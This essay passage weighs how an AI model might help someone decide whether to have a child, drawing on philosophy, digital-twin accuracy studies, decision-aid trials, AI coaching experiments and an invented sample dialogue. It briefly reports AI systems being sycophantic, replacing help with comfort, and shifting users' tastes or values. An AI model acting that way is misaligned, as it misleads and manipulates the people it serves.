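Those votes are plausible, because living a certain life can make a person approve of it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Deborah, who has decided to have a baby and must choose when to conceive. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will probably bond so strongly with that child that she would not swap them for the healthier one she could have had. She should obviously wait, even though she would later be glad if she hadn't.

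The reverse can happen too. Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards, and her book would then fall short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and know that the book would have met them. So she will regret either choice. An assistant could correctly predict how Deborah and Cheragh would feel afterwards and still not know what to tell either of them.

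### Putting numbers on two sets of values

Pettigrew, who spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, would combine the two sets of values in the weighted sum described earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 34-year-old's present values rate having a child at 40 and not having one at 60, while a parent's values rate the same two lives at 80 and 50. With weight *w* on the parent's values, the totals are:

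child = 40 × (1 − w) + 80 × w = 40 + 40w

no child = 60 × (1 − w) + 50 × w = 60 − 10w

| Weight on the parent's values | Child | No child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 54 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 |

The totals are equal at a weight of 0.4. A lower weight favors staying childless, and a higher weight favors having a child.

More data would not settle whether the 34-year-old should give a parent's values a weight above or below 0.4. If better research showed that having a child would score 70 by a parent's values instead of 80, the tipping point would move to 0.5, but the person would still have to choose a weight. Pettigrew mentions several candidates for which values to use, including those someone holds when deciding, those they will hold when they feel the effects, and those they hold for longest. Using only the values held when deciding means a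 weight of 0, so the person would not have a child. Using those held when the effects are felt means a weight close to 1, so they would. The longest-held values would probably be the parent's too, since someone who becomes a parent at 35 may remain one for fifty years. But that rule would also justify almost any change of values, however it came about, provided it happened early and lasted.

The result also depends on which selves' ratings count. Under Pettigrew's rule, only selves who would exist if the person chose an option get to rate it. The parent never exists if there is no child, so the parent's rating of 50 for the childless life doesn't count. If the childless 34-year-old keeps their present values, that life scores 60 whatever the weight, and the tipping point rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If they come to rate that life at 70, the tipping point rises to about 0.67.

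Pettigrew does not average beliefs this way. He compares the person to someone deciding on behalf of a group. Nobody in the group can complain if that decision-maker relies on their own well-informed beliefs, because everyone wants the beliefs to be accurate, but the others can complain if the decision-maker relies on their own values. This distinction is a good guide to the limits of an assistant's authority. The assistant may well know more than the 34-year-old about what parents' lives are like, and it can correct mistaken beliefs about that, but knowing more does not entitle it to decide how much a possible future self should count.

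### The case for letting AI predict

Some philosophers and bioethicists are more hopeful. Their most developed proposal concerns patients who can no longer make decisions. Relatives usually have to judge what the patient would have wanted, which they find very stressful and often get wrong. Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested predicting the patient's preference from surveys of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that this ignored the patient's own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version that uses a language model further trained on material by or about the patient. They report that a similar early system, which two critics of the proposal helped to build, was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as relatives or better.

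Earp and colleagues admit that such predictions are hard to check. If patients recover, what they say may differ from what they would have said before, and an illness may have transformed them so much that it is unclear whether they are still the same person. An established method is to ask healthy people what treatment they would want in an imagined situation and see whether the system predicts their answers. Most of these people have never been in that situation, so their answers are not fully informed choices, and the test cannot show whether the system predicts what people would choose if they were fully informed.

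The best argument for the medical predictor is that someone has to decide and nobody can ask the patient, so an imperfect guess may be the most respectful option. The 34-year-old can speak for themselves, so they don't need a substitute. Villiger reports that the bioethicist Schwan thinks a predictor might help justify overruling patients who can decide for themselves, if their decision conflicts sufficiently with their deeper commitments. Doing this with a decision about parenthood would be extreme paternalism, based on values the system had only inferred.

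In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (August 2026), Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues extend the idea to people facing big personal decisions. A digital life model would simulate how someone's life might unfold under different conditions, so that they could better understand how likely each outcome is and how much they would value it. Register and colleagues claim that a successful model could in principle make transformative choices both more rational and more authentic. They leave open whether anyone can build one, because minds are complex, people and their surroundings affect each other, and values change. They also warn that a model could improperly shape the user's decision.

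### Other people's values, or the user's values about other things

Villiger argues that such a model must base its prediction either on other people's experience of parenthood or on the user's own values about things like jobs, holidays and flats. These two sources may disagree. Parents who resemble the 34-year-old may mostly be glad they had children, while the 34-year-old's own record shows a dislike of every commitment they couldn't get out of. Villiger asks how to choose between the two sources but offers no answer.

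His argument assumes that the AI is free of bias and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exists, so a better model would face the same dilemma. In a footnote he adds that how parenthood changes someone depends partly on the child they have, and that there is no data on a child who has not been conceived.

Another approach would be to learn from people's behavior instead of their ratings, as Netflix does when it recommends films. Villiger rejects this for transformative choices because people who choose parenthood do not know beforehand which option is better for them, so their choices cannot reveal it. He also describes the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's warning that a recommendation system can become more accurate by changing its users' tastes to match its predictions, since people often come to like what they see repeatedly. With parenthood, this could happen in a single step.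 If an assistant predicts that the 34-year-old would choose to be a parent, and they have a child and come to love the child, the prediction looks correct. If the assistant had predicted the opposite, a contented childless life might have seemed to confirm that too.

However, the dilemma proves less than Villiger wants. Evidence about similar cases can support a reasonable estimate of how the 34-year-old would rate parenthood, as it does in weather forecasting, even if it cannot determine the weight *w*. Experiments are needed to test whether a model can make such estimates accurately for individuals.

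### How well models predict individual people

Researchers have tested language models on a much easier task, answering survey questions as a particular living person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes on subjects such as politics, privacy and job preferences. The researchers gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, collected over about 145 minutes. The person and the model, acting as that person's "digital twin", then answered the same new questions. An accuracy of 1 means their answers were identical, and a one-point miss on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers.

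| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is not much better than the 0.629 that random answers score. The extra hours of questions added almost nothing to accuracy beyond facts such as age, sex and income. They did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence. An accuracy of 0.748 means that the twins missed by about a quarter of the scale on average, or 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the invented example, the 34-year-old's present ratings of the two lives are only 20 points apart.

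Other results look better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier system built from interviews, which scored 0.83 on a large US social survey, compared with 0.74 for a version that used only demographic facts. Those scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they are higher than raw accuracy. In another project, the same adjustment raised a score from 0.72 to 0.88. Peng and colleagues suspect that some of the questions in this earlier work were already in the models' training data. They also note that the interview study calculated its correlations across questions, separately for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting how most people answer each question, without any information about the individual.

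Two papers from 2026 support this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires, and found that many had low average error simply because they stayed close to the population's typical answers. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only to a limited extent. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* similarly warns that a simulated person can give plausible answers that differ from the real person's. A prediction close to the average is particularly unhelpful to someone who wants to know whether they would be one of the unhappy parents.

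Newer models with more data may do much better, so it would be unwise to base the case for declining on current models' errors. But even perfect scores on these tests would not show that a model can predict the judgments of someone whose values have changed. The people in the studies had much the same values when they supplied their data as when they answered the new questions, and the researchers could check the model's answers against theirs. The parent whom the 34-year-old might become does not exist yet and cannot supply answers. If they have a child, they can say how they rate parenthood, but nobody will learn how they would have rated a childless life at 64. Even if a model predicted both ratings correctly, it would still need a way to weigh one against the other.

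### When the user's values move during the conversation

An assistant that knows someone for years has a further difficulty, which Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines a personalised adviser that models both who the user is and who they want to become, and gives advice that brings the two closer together. The user may come to reject how the adviser models them. If the adviser then keeps to the old values, or "drops anchor", it may hold the user to a self they have outgrown, but if it accepts every new statement, it may encourage a passing mood.

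Suppose the 34-year-old had told the assistant for two years that they never wanted children, and this month wrote that they do. Lang's account allows three explanations. The assistant may have misunderstood them, their values may have changed, or they may still hold the old values but find them hard to live by. "I never thought that" suggests a misunderstanding, while "I no longer think that" suggests a change. The third is the hardest to detect, because someone giving in to pressure can sound exactly like someone who has changed their mind.

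Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser points out the discrepancy and says why it is sceptical, and the user gives reasons. An abrupt and unexplained change calls for more explanation than a small one. Lang presents this as a middle way between paternalism and docility. The adviser would have to ask gently, since few people would welcome having to justify a change of heart about children to software. The approach also helps more with changes that have already happened than with future ones. Lang would accept a transformative experience as a good reason for a sudden change of values, but the 34-year-old has not had the experience yet and can't give reasons on behalf of the person they would become.

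### What the assistant should and should not decline

All this supports declining one estimate, that of what the person would choose if informed. This is much narrower than OpenAI's rule against giving an answer to some high-stakes personal questions. The assistant can still say how other people fared, describe what the 34-year-old seems to value now, and explain what would follow from a given weight. It can also do the calculation above with the user's rough numbers, as long as it lets the user choose *w* and shows at what value of *w* the answer changes.

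An assistant should sometimes estimate what the person would choose if informed. When the missing information is an ordinary fact, the case resembles the glass of bleach. For example, someone may plan to emigrate because they believe their husband could work abroad, when the visa forbids it. They would very probably choose differently if they knew, and the assistant can tell them so.

How much weight each set of values gets also stops mattering if they all rank the same option first. If a parent's values had rated having a child at 45 and not having one at 50, staying childless would have scored higher at every weight. For someone deciding whether to leave a violent partner, it is hard to think of a reasonable set of values that favours staying. The assistant needs to apply this test carefully, because it relies on a forecast of future values and because one life may produce values that favour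 only that life. It should decline to estimate the choice when the values could plausibly conflict and the answer depends on how much each counts.

### Whether declining abandons the user

A person who has spent months on a decision may take "I can't work that out" as a brush-off. They asked because they were stuck, and a good friend would at least offer a guess. Declining also leaves them to rely on their own forecast, and the German research on life satisfaction found that people's forecasts are often wrong. And the 34-year-old may lose the chance to have a child by waiting for certainty.

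This charge is fair against an assistant that declines and offers nothing else, but it is weaker against one that declines only to estimate the informed choice. That assistant still gives the user a forecast for people like them, which is the part that could correct the user's own forecast. A friend's guess is also less risky than an assistant's, because people know that friends guess and can tell the friend later if the guess was wrong. An estimate from an assistant that has read the user's diary can seem like a finding about who they really are, and a user who acts on it may never discover that it was baseless.

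Declining to give an estimate is honest if the assistant has no reliable one and says so. It would be paternalistic to withhold a reliable estimate on the grounds that people ought to make up their own minds. The assistant also should not justify declining by claiming that nobody can know anything about what parenthood would be like for someone else. Dougherty and colleagues have a good case that people can, and presenting that dispute as settled would also be false confidence.

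Declining to estimate what a person would choose if informed can sway a hesitant person against having a child, as caveats about statistics can. The assistant should therefore say that it cannot make the estimate for life with a child or without one, and then move straight on to something it can do.

Two replies would be poor ones. "From the way you write about your friend's baby, I think you'd choose to be a parent" treats warm words about someone else's child as evidence of how the user would value having their own. "Only you can know that" is not even true, since the 34-year-old doesn't know either, and it leaves them where they started. Suppose they have mentioned that they love their free evenings and their travel, but suspect they would mind losing them less if they had a child. A better reply would be:

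> I can't work that out, and a guess from me might sound more certain than it is. I'd have to know how you'd see things after years as a parent and after years without children, then decide which view should count for more. I don't know of any evidence that could settle that for you, and it's as much of a problem for staying childless as for having a child. Going by what you care about now, you seem to lean towards not having a child, mostly because of your evenings and your travel. You've also said you might mind losing those less once you were a parent. How do you feel about changing in that way? Some people would welcome it, and others would feel they'd lost something important. I can also look for how people as unsure as you are have got on, with and without children, but that would be a forecast about a group, so it could be wrong for you. If a particular fact would change your mind,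 I can try to find it.

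## Helping the person reason towards their own decision

The last reply asked the 34-year-old how they feel about changing. The fifth stance is to help them reason towards their own decision. The assistant doesn't need to estimate how valuable parenthood would be to them, but it does need to help them make more progress than they would alone.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, describes an AI coach along these lines. The user does most of the talking, the coach asks questions and pushes back where something seems wrong, and together they plan experiments and check-ins. The goal is to help people make decisions they will later endorse. Later endorsement is a doubtful goal for transformative choices because, as Deborah's case showed, the choice itself can lead the person to endorse it. A more modest goal is for the person to understand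 their present reasons, hear from the people affected and not miss a better option.

### Six methods

The first method is to clarify values, and it seems to work best when people talk about their own past. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between young adults and an AI agent that helped them reflect on their careers. Participants drew a conclusion about themselves in 14.6% of their messages during the first, autobiographical session, but in 2.8% while planning. So an assistant can ask the 34-year-old which evenings of the past year they would hate to have missed, and then whether they would give up long trips to keep those evenings. It should not ask them to rank "freedom" and "family". The answers show what the person values now, but can't show what they would value as a parent, or how much an attachment they have never felt would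 matter to them.

Next, the assistant can widen a yes-or-no question. Someone who asks "Should I have a child?" might really be choosing between trying this year, waiting until 36, adopting, fostering, and staying childless while being closely involved with a friend's children. But Villiger points out that if the new options are worse on average than the old ones, someone who stops searching once they find a good enough option may end up with a worse one. Two or three new options that fit what the person has said are probably enough. These may also be as hard to evaluate as the original ones, since fostering can change a person as much as having a baby.

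Partial or reversible trials suit some choices very well. Catholic religious orders require newcomers to spend at least a year as novices before taking first vows. Parenthood has no such trial period, but the 34-year-old could test parts of it by living on a reduced income for three months or looking after a friend's toddler every Saturday. They should write down beforehand what result would change their mind, because otherwise they may take any result as support for what they already wanted. Such trials test money, routine and patience, but not what it is like to love one's own child, so enjoying or disliking the Saturdays is only weak evidence for or against becoming a parent.

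The assistant can also name pressures and biases. It might ask who would be disappointed by each choice, and whether the person's reasons would still hold if no one would be. It should raise possible biases on both sides, because telling a hesitant person that they may have "status quo bias" is an argument for having the child, even if it sounds neutral. Without their mother's hints about grandchildren, the 34-year-old may still have no settled preference. Wanting to give her a grandchild may also be a sincere wish of their own.

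The decision also affects other people. A partner who says they would be "content either way" about having a child may be willing to get up at three every morning, or may just want to avoid an argument. The assistant can suggest that both partners separately write down what they would do and give up, then compare notes. If the plan depends on a grandmother for childcare, the couple should ask her whether she is willing. But consulting others has limits, because the partner doesn't know what kind of parent they would become either, and nobody can consult the future child.

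Finally, the person can set a date to decide. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised his friend Joseph Priestley to list reasons for and against in two columns over three or four days, cross out those that balanced, and decide once another day or two had brought nothing new. Someone considering a child will need longer than a week, but Franklin's stopping rule is still a good one. The date might depend on a clinic's age limit, for example, or on how long the person can bear to be undecided. Reaching it ends the search but adds nothing to what the person knows about being a parent.

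### Evidence from decision aids

The best evidence that people can be helped to decide without being told what to choose comes from patient decision aids. Besides giving information, these help patients work out which features of each option matter to them. A review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) compares people who used an aid with people who received usual care:

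| Outcome | Effect of the decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matched the person's informed values | 75% more likely | 21 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

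The reviewers have moderate confidence in the first result and high confidence in the others. These results strongly support giving people information together with help sorting out their values. They don't show how much the values exercises help by themselves, because the aids also provided facts. According to NZ Doctor, none of the trials measured whether patients got the health outcomes they cared about.

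The first row also means less for a transformative choice, which may change what the person values. A patient choosing a knee operation will probably want much the same things from the knee next year, but if the 34-year-old makes a choice that matches their present values, they in effect give no weight to the values they would have as a parent. An aid could clarify what they want now and still leave them overconfident about the whole decision.

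### When counsellors try not to steer

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for strengthening someone's motivation to make a particular change, such as drinking less. Its practitioners know a lot about steering people, so their views on when not to do it are useful. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, a talk to fellow practitioners, Miller (2012) gave deciding whether to have children as a clear case for staying neutral. At the other extreme, he would steer a soldier who plays Russian roulette.

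For cases in between, Miller recommends a colleague's "waitress test". The counsellor considers whether a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, would accept that the counsellor has no opinion about this client's choice. She presumably wouldn't mind if the choice were about having a child, but would object if it were about driving drunk. The test doesn't settle every case, and experts disagree about some. UNC School of Medicine's *counseling with neutrality 2* (2025) lists a woman sent for treatment after her third drink-driving conviction among the possible cases for neutrality, whereas Miller is inclined to steer drunk drivers because they endanger others.

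Advisers can sway a decision without stating an opinion, through what they choose to follow up. Miller explains that people tend to move towards a position when they argue for it without feeling pushed. Suppose a client is deciding whether to have children, and the counsellor says "tell me more" whenever they mention loneliness but moves on whenever they mention travel. The client will spend most of the hour explaining why life without children would be lonely, and may end up convinced. A 1966 analysis of Carl Rogers's transcripts found that even he, though famous for letting clients lead, responded more to some kinds of statement than others. Rogers denied doing so. Miller recommends giving both sides equal attention when asking questions, affirming and summarising.

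A balanced list of pros and cons can still push a person towards one option. In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer found that weighing the pros and cons of a goal made people less committed to it if they were still undecided, and more committed if they had already chosen it. Listing the pros and cons of having a child may therefore push an undecided person towards staying childless. Listing the pros and cons of both options seems safer, though I know of no reason to think that this removes the effect entirely.

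UNC School of Medicine also recommends telling clients at the start that the process may be uncomfortable, and that the counsellor will remain neutral until they decide and then help them move on with their choice. An assistant can do this in a sentence or two. This reduces paternalism, because a user who would prefer an opinion can ask for one.

### Trials of AI that asks questions

Asking questions can leave people less settled. Nepal and colleagues analysed conversations from a randomised trial in which people reflected on their careers over four days. Some talked to an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while others answered nearly the same questions in a plain written form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the agent's users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also a little more flexible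 about their careers, and a month later they had explored more widely. These effects might be bad for some people but help those who had settled too early.

The researchers coded all 17,930 messages from both studies. In the larger study, about 15% of answers to the agent's requests for a decision were noncommittal, such as "a combination of both" or "I don't know". The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded those commitments less firmly than any others. Participants who received more requests for a decision reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers accounted for initial doubt.

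This result was the only one of 32 to hold up, and the test included just 107 people. Causation could also run the other way, since indecisive people gave the agent more reasons to ask again. Still, Nepal and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that an assistant should ask for a decision once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and avoid praising an option while asking someone to choose, as the agent did in nearly half of its requests.

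The transcripts also show that it can be hard to get a model to challenge people. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but only 1.2% of its messages contained a challenge, and more than half of the participants never received one. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

Feeling accountable to someone may help more once a person has chosen a goal. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which 517 people set three career goals for the coming month. Some worked with Leon, an AI coach built on Claude Sonnet, some filled in a questionnaire on similar topics, and some had no support. The study attributes the progress people made to social accountability. Feeling accountable to an assistant could help the 34-year-old keep an appointment they have already decided to make. It is less welcome while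 they are still deciding whether they want a child, because it might push them to give the assistant an answer.

Other trials provide weaker evidence on whether asking is better than advising. *Putting AI into career coaching* (2026) reports that a coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings among 82 people, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, so any friendly conversation might have done the same. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) studied people facing big life decisions, but it compared two versions of an agent that refused to give advice, so it didn't test asking against advising. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) had 62 people write about a big decision until they had nothing to add, and then introduced an agent. An assistant could use the same order whatever the trial found, because people would then have a record of what they thought before any AI was involved.

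### Committing to an option

The 34-year-old may use all six methods and find that the reasons still don't favour either life. If the two lives are on a par, Chang thinks the person can create a new reason by committing to one of them, which means putting their will behind some feature of it. In Villiger's example, someone torn between medicine and philosophy might resolve to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being, which gives them a new reason to become a physician. They could also choose medicine without putting their will behind any feature of it. Chang calls this drifting, though Ullmann-Margalit uses the term in a different sense.

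People can't use this power to justify anything they like, because it applies only where the existing reasons favour neither option. Nobody can make it reasonable to stay with a violent partner by committing to it. Parenthood is a harder case because the 34-year-old may not know whether the options are on a par. If one is much better in ways they can't yet see, committing to the other won't make up for the difference. The parent they become might also not share the commitment. But a commitment can still give them a reason of their own to go ahead without knowing.

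According to Villiger, an assistant can help someone commit in two ways. A conversation may lead the person to think of a reason for themselves, or they may find one in the assistant's text and adopt it. Although the second way seems to hand part of the decision to the assistant, Villiger thinks a reason becomes the person's own once they recognise and adopt it. Similarly, a reader can find a line in a novel that makes sense of their life without the novelist making their decision. But Villiger thinks it would be wrong to ask ChatGPT which career is better and commit to whatever it answers.

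This seems right about ownership, but recognising a reason is an easy test to pass. Unlike a novelist, who doesn't know the reader, an assistant can write a sentence to fit someone's diary, and a sentence that fits so well may feel true even if it isn't. Nepal and colleagues mention an earlier journaling tool, DiaryMate, whose users adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. In their own study, only two of the participants' 6,491 messages shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's previous two messages. Participants almost never copied the agent's words, then, but they may still have borrowed its ideas. *Reflective Agency*, which proposes principles for AI tools that support self-reflection, puts "internal origination" first and warns that too much automation can erode people's agency.

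An assistant can make the test harder to pass by asking for the person's own reasons before offering any, and by offering reasons for both options when it does. If the person adopts one of the assistant's reasons, it can suggest that they explain it to their partner a few days later without looking at the chat. If they can no longer explain the reason, it probably wasn't important to their decision.

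### Questions that steer and reflection without end

"Would you regret not having children?" is a leading question unless the assistant also asks about regretting having them. The conversation itself may also steer people in less obvious ways. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, introduced as a thinking partner, while others read a fixed AI-written response to it. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The dilemmas belonged to other people, so the effect on someone's own decision may differ. But if the 34-year-old's priorities shifted this way during a chat, they might give less thought to their partner and the child, and the values they stated then would reflect the shift rather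 than their settled view. Asking about their values again a few days later would help.

Good questions can also make people too trusting. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant and planted errors in some of its answers. When the assistant asked clarifying questions first, people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the task the questions had addressed. So the 34-year-old may be less likely to notice if an assistant asks carefully about their savings and then gets the cost of childcare wrong.

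Reflection can also go on too long. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) argues that a model's willingness to keep analysing an unresolvable question may encourage people to ruminate when they need to accept their situation or act. The paper does not measure this, but it is plausible, since a friend would eventually get tired and change the subject. If three conversations in a row contain nothing new, the assistant should say so and suggest taking a break or setting a date to decide. It shouldn't demand a decision, given what happened in the career trial.

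### Comfort in place of help

An assistant that avoids giving advice may offer reassurance instead. Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. In their example, a frightened user who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. An assistant that makes this mistake tells the user to take time to process the loss and that they aren't alone, but says little or nothing about claiming unemployment benefits or working out their monthly costs.

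The benchmark, released in October 2026, uses a deletion test. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence from a reply and check whether the rest still helps with the user's goal. Eighteen models answered 230 invented scenarios, and the two researchers scored 4,134 replies without knowing which model had written them. In 130 scenarios, an awkward fact stood in the way of the user's goal, and some of those users were also distressed. In another 35, the user wanted only emotional support, and a reply failed if it instead tried to solve problems the user hadn't asked for help with.

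| Model | Comfort replaced help | Problem-solving replaced comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

The strongest models had almost stopped replacing help with comfort by then, but small and older ones had not. Across all the models, comfort replaced help in 14.1% of relationship scenarios, 13.0% of career scenarios and 11.9% of parenting scenarios, compared with 2.8% of legal ones. Training seems able to reduce the problem. Across successive versions of the open model OLMo-2, training on preferred answers cut the rate from 52.3% to 13.8% in scenarios that combined distress with an awkward fact.

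Goal displacement differs from sycophancy. An assistant can flatter someone's plan and still point out the fact that will make it fail, or it can be warm without flattery and never get to the point. In a separate set of 80 replies, human raters found sycophancy in 28 and goal displacement in 6, with only 3 showing both.

The researchers wrote all the scenarios in English and scored only the first reply, so the benchmark can't detect an assistant that starts well and then offers only sympathy. The deletion test is still a good check on any reply in a longer conversation. UNC School of Medicine's sample dialogue with an undecided client would do badly on it, since the counsellor mostly tells the client that the situation is difficult and their feelings are normal. That may be fine for a few minutes of a counselling session, but if the 34-year-old gets three such replies from an assistant, they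 have learned nothing. If they write that they are worn out and just want to say so, however, the assistant shouldn't reply with a list of options.

### A sample conversation

Here is how the methods might fit together. The conversation is invented and starts again from "Should I have a child?"

> What has made you think about it now? Would you like facts, other people's experiences or help thinking it through? If you're worried about time, I can start there once I know the age of whoever would carry the pregnancy.

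These are the two opening questions suggested earlier, with an offer of facts in case the person doesn't want to talk about themselves.

The user replies that they are 34, that a close friend has just had a baby and that their partner would be content either way. They have been thinking about the decision for a year without reaching one and want help thinking.

> Then I'll mostly ask questions, and I'll try not to push you either way. You can tell me if you'd prefer something else. Before I add any ideas, could you write down two memories, one of an evening or a trip from the past year and one of time you spent with a child? They can be good or bad.

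Here the assistant briefly says that it is neutral and gets the person's own words first. It asks for both memories in the same way, because asking for a wonderful trip but only an ordinary hour with a baby would have favored the trip.

They describe loving a week of walking alone in Norway. They were bored during an afternoon with their friend's daughter until she fell asleep on their chest, and then they were surprised by how moved they felt. They add that their mother says they'll regret waiting.

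> So the week alone mattered to you, and the afternoon was dull until a moment that moved you. Have I got the balance right? Your mother may be right that waiting has a downside, and we can check the facts on that. But if she told you tomorrow that she'd be happy with either choice, what would change?

The summary leaves the second memory as mixed as it was, whereas an assistant eager to encourage the user might have called the sleeping baby a sign. The reply also separates the factual part of the mother's warning, which the assistant can check, from the pressure, which only the user can assess.

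They say they would be relieved but still wouldn't know. Then they ask how people like them usually end up feeling.

> I don't have a good figure for people as unsure as you, because most surveys group them with people who always wanted children. Research on other big changes suggests that we often misjudge how long our feelings will last, so I'd be wary of a strong prediction either way. You may also have more than two options. You could try soon, wait until a date you choose, or decide against having a child and perhaps see more of your friend's daughter. Would you like to read accounts by people who were unsure and made different choices?

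The assistant presents the data because the user asked for it, and explains why it doesn't settle much. Widening the question then gives the user something to do besides predicting how they will feel.

The person says yes, and the assistant finds four accounts, two by parents and two by people who stayed childless. The person keeps thinking about the one by a father who hadn't been alone in his flat for two years.

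> Was that new to you, or did he put into words a fear you already had? He's only one person, and the other parent said she gets a day to herself most weeks. You could test a small part of this by looking after your friend's daughter every other Saturday for two months. Before you start, you and your partner could each write down what you'd be willing to give up for a child, and then compare. The Saturdays won't show you what it's like to love your own child, so I wouldn't read too much into them.

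Mentioning the second parent is the riskiest choice in the conversation, because it answers a fear about parenthood with reassurance. It is fair only if the assistant would also have brought up the father's account if the happier account had been the one that stayed with the person. The written exercise gets the partner to say more than "content either way".

Two months later, they say the Saturdays went well and their partner has offered to work four days a week. But they still miss their free weekends and can't say that either side has the better reasons.

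> More facts may not settle this. The philosopher L. A. Paul suggests asking whether you'd want to find out what a life is like, even if it turned out to be hard. You could ask that about raising a child and about the next thirty years without one. Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, thinks that when your reasons don't settle a choice, you can choose a life by deciding what you want to stand for. Other people disagree with both of them. You'd also still need to think about your partner and the child. Does either idea help? It's fine if not.

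The assistant should introduce the revelation frame late and apply it to both lives, as recommended earlier. Offering Chang's idea alongside it makes the person less likely to treat Paul's question as the only one left.

The person writes that they think they'd like to find out what being a parent is like. A minute later they add that they aren't sure they mean it.

> Then "not sure" is your answer for now, and I won't keep asking. Would you like to pick a date to come back to this? Before then, you could write a few lines on why having a child would make sense for you and a few on why not having one would, without my help so that the words are yours. If nothing new has come up by that date, talking to me more probably won't add much. You could decide then, or decide to wait and choose another date.

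The assistant accepts the second message as an answer and lets the person choose the date, rather than congratulating them after the first message and starting to make plans. They may come back on that date, still torn, and ask what the assistant thinks they should do.

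## Whether to recommend an option when asked

The 34-year-old comes back on the date they chose, still torn, and writes, "Just tell me what you would do." The assistant had said it would try not to push them either way, but also that they could ask for something else. Replying with another question would break that offer. But if the assistant simply answered "have the child," it would be deciding how much the values they would hold as a parent should count, which it has no way of knowing.

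### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when a user asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" and should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because earlier that year it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable. Such a model would mostly have given advice that reflected the user's mood.

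This rule goes by the topic of the question, which is a problem because people in very different situations might use the same words to ask whether to leave a partner. Someone who is bored three months into a relationship may just want an opinion, while someone whose boyfriend hits them needs to hear that they are in danger. The rule suits a person torn between a good relationship and a job abroad much better.

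OpenAI's current position is looser. On 29 October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Read broadly, this would allow an answer about the boyfriend. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so their answers may differ from what it describes.

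OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, already asked models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to give critical feedback when appropriate. Both requests are reasonable, but they don't specify what a model should do when someone asks to be steered.

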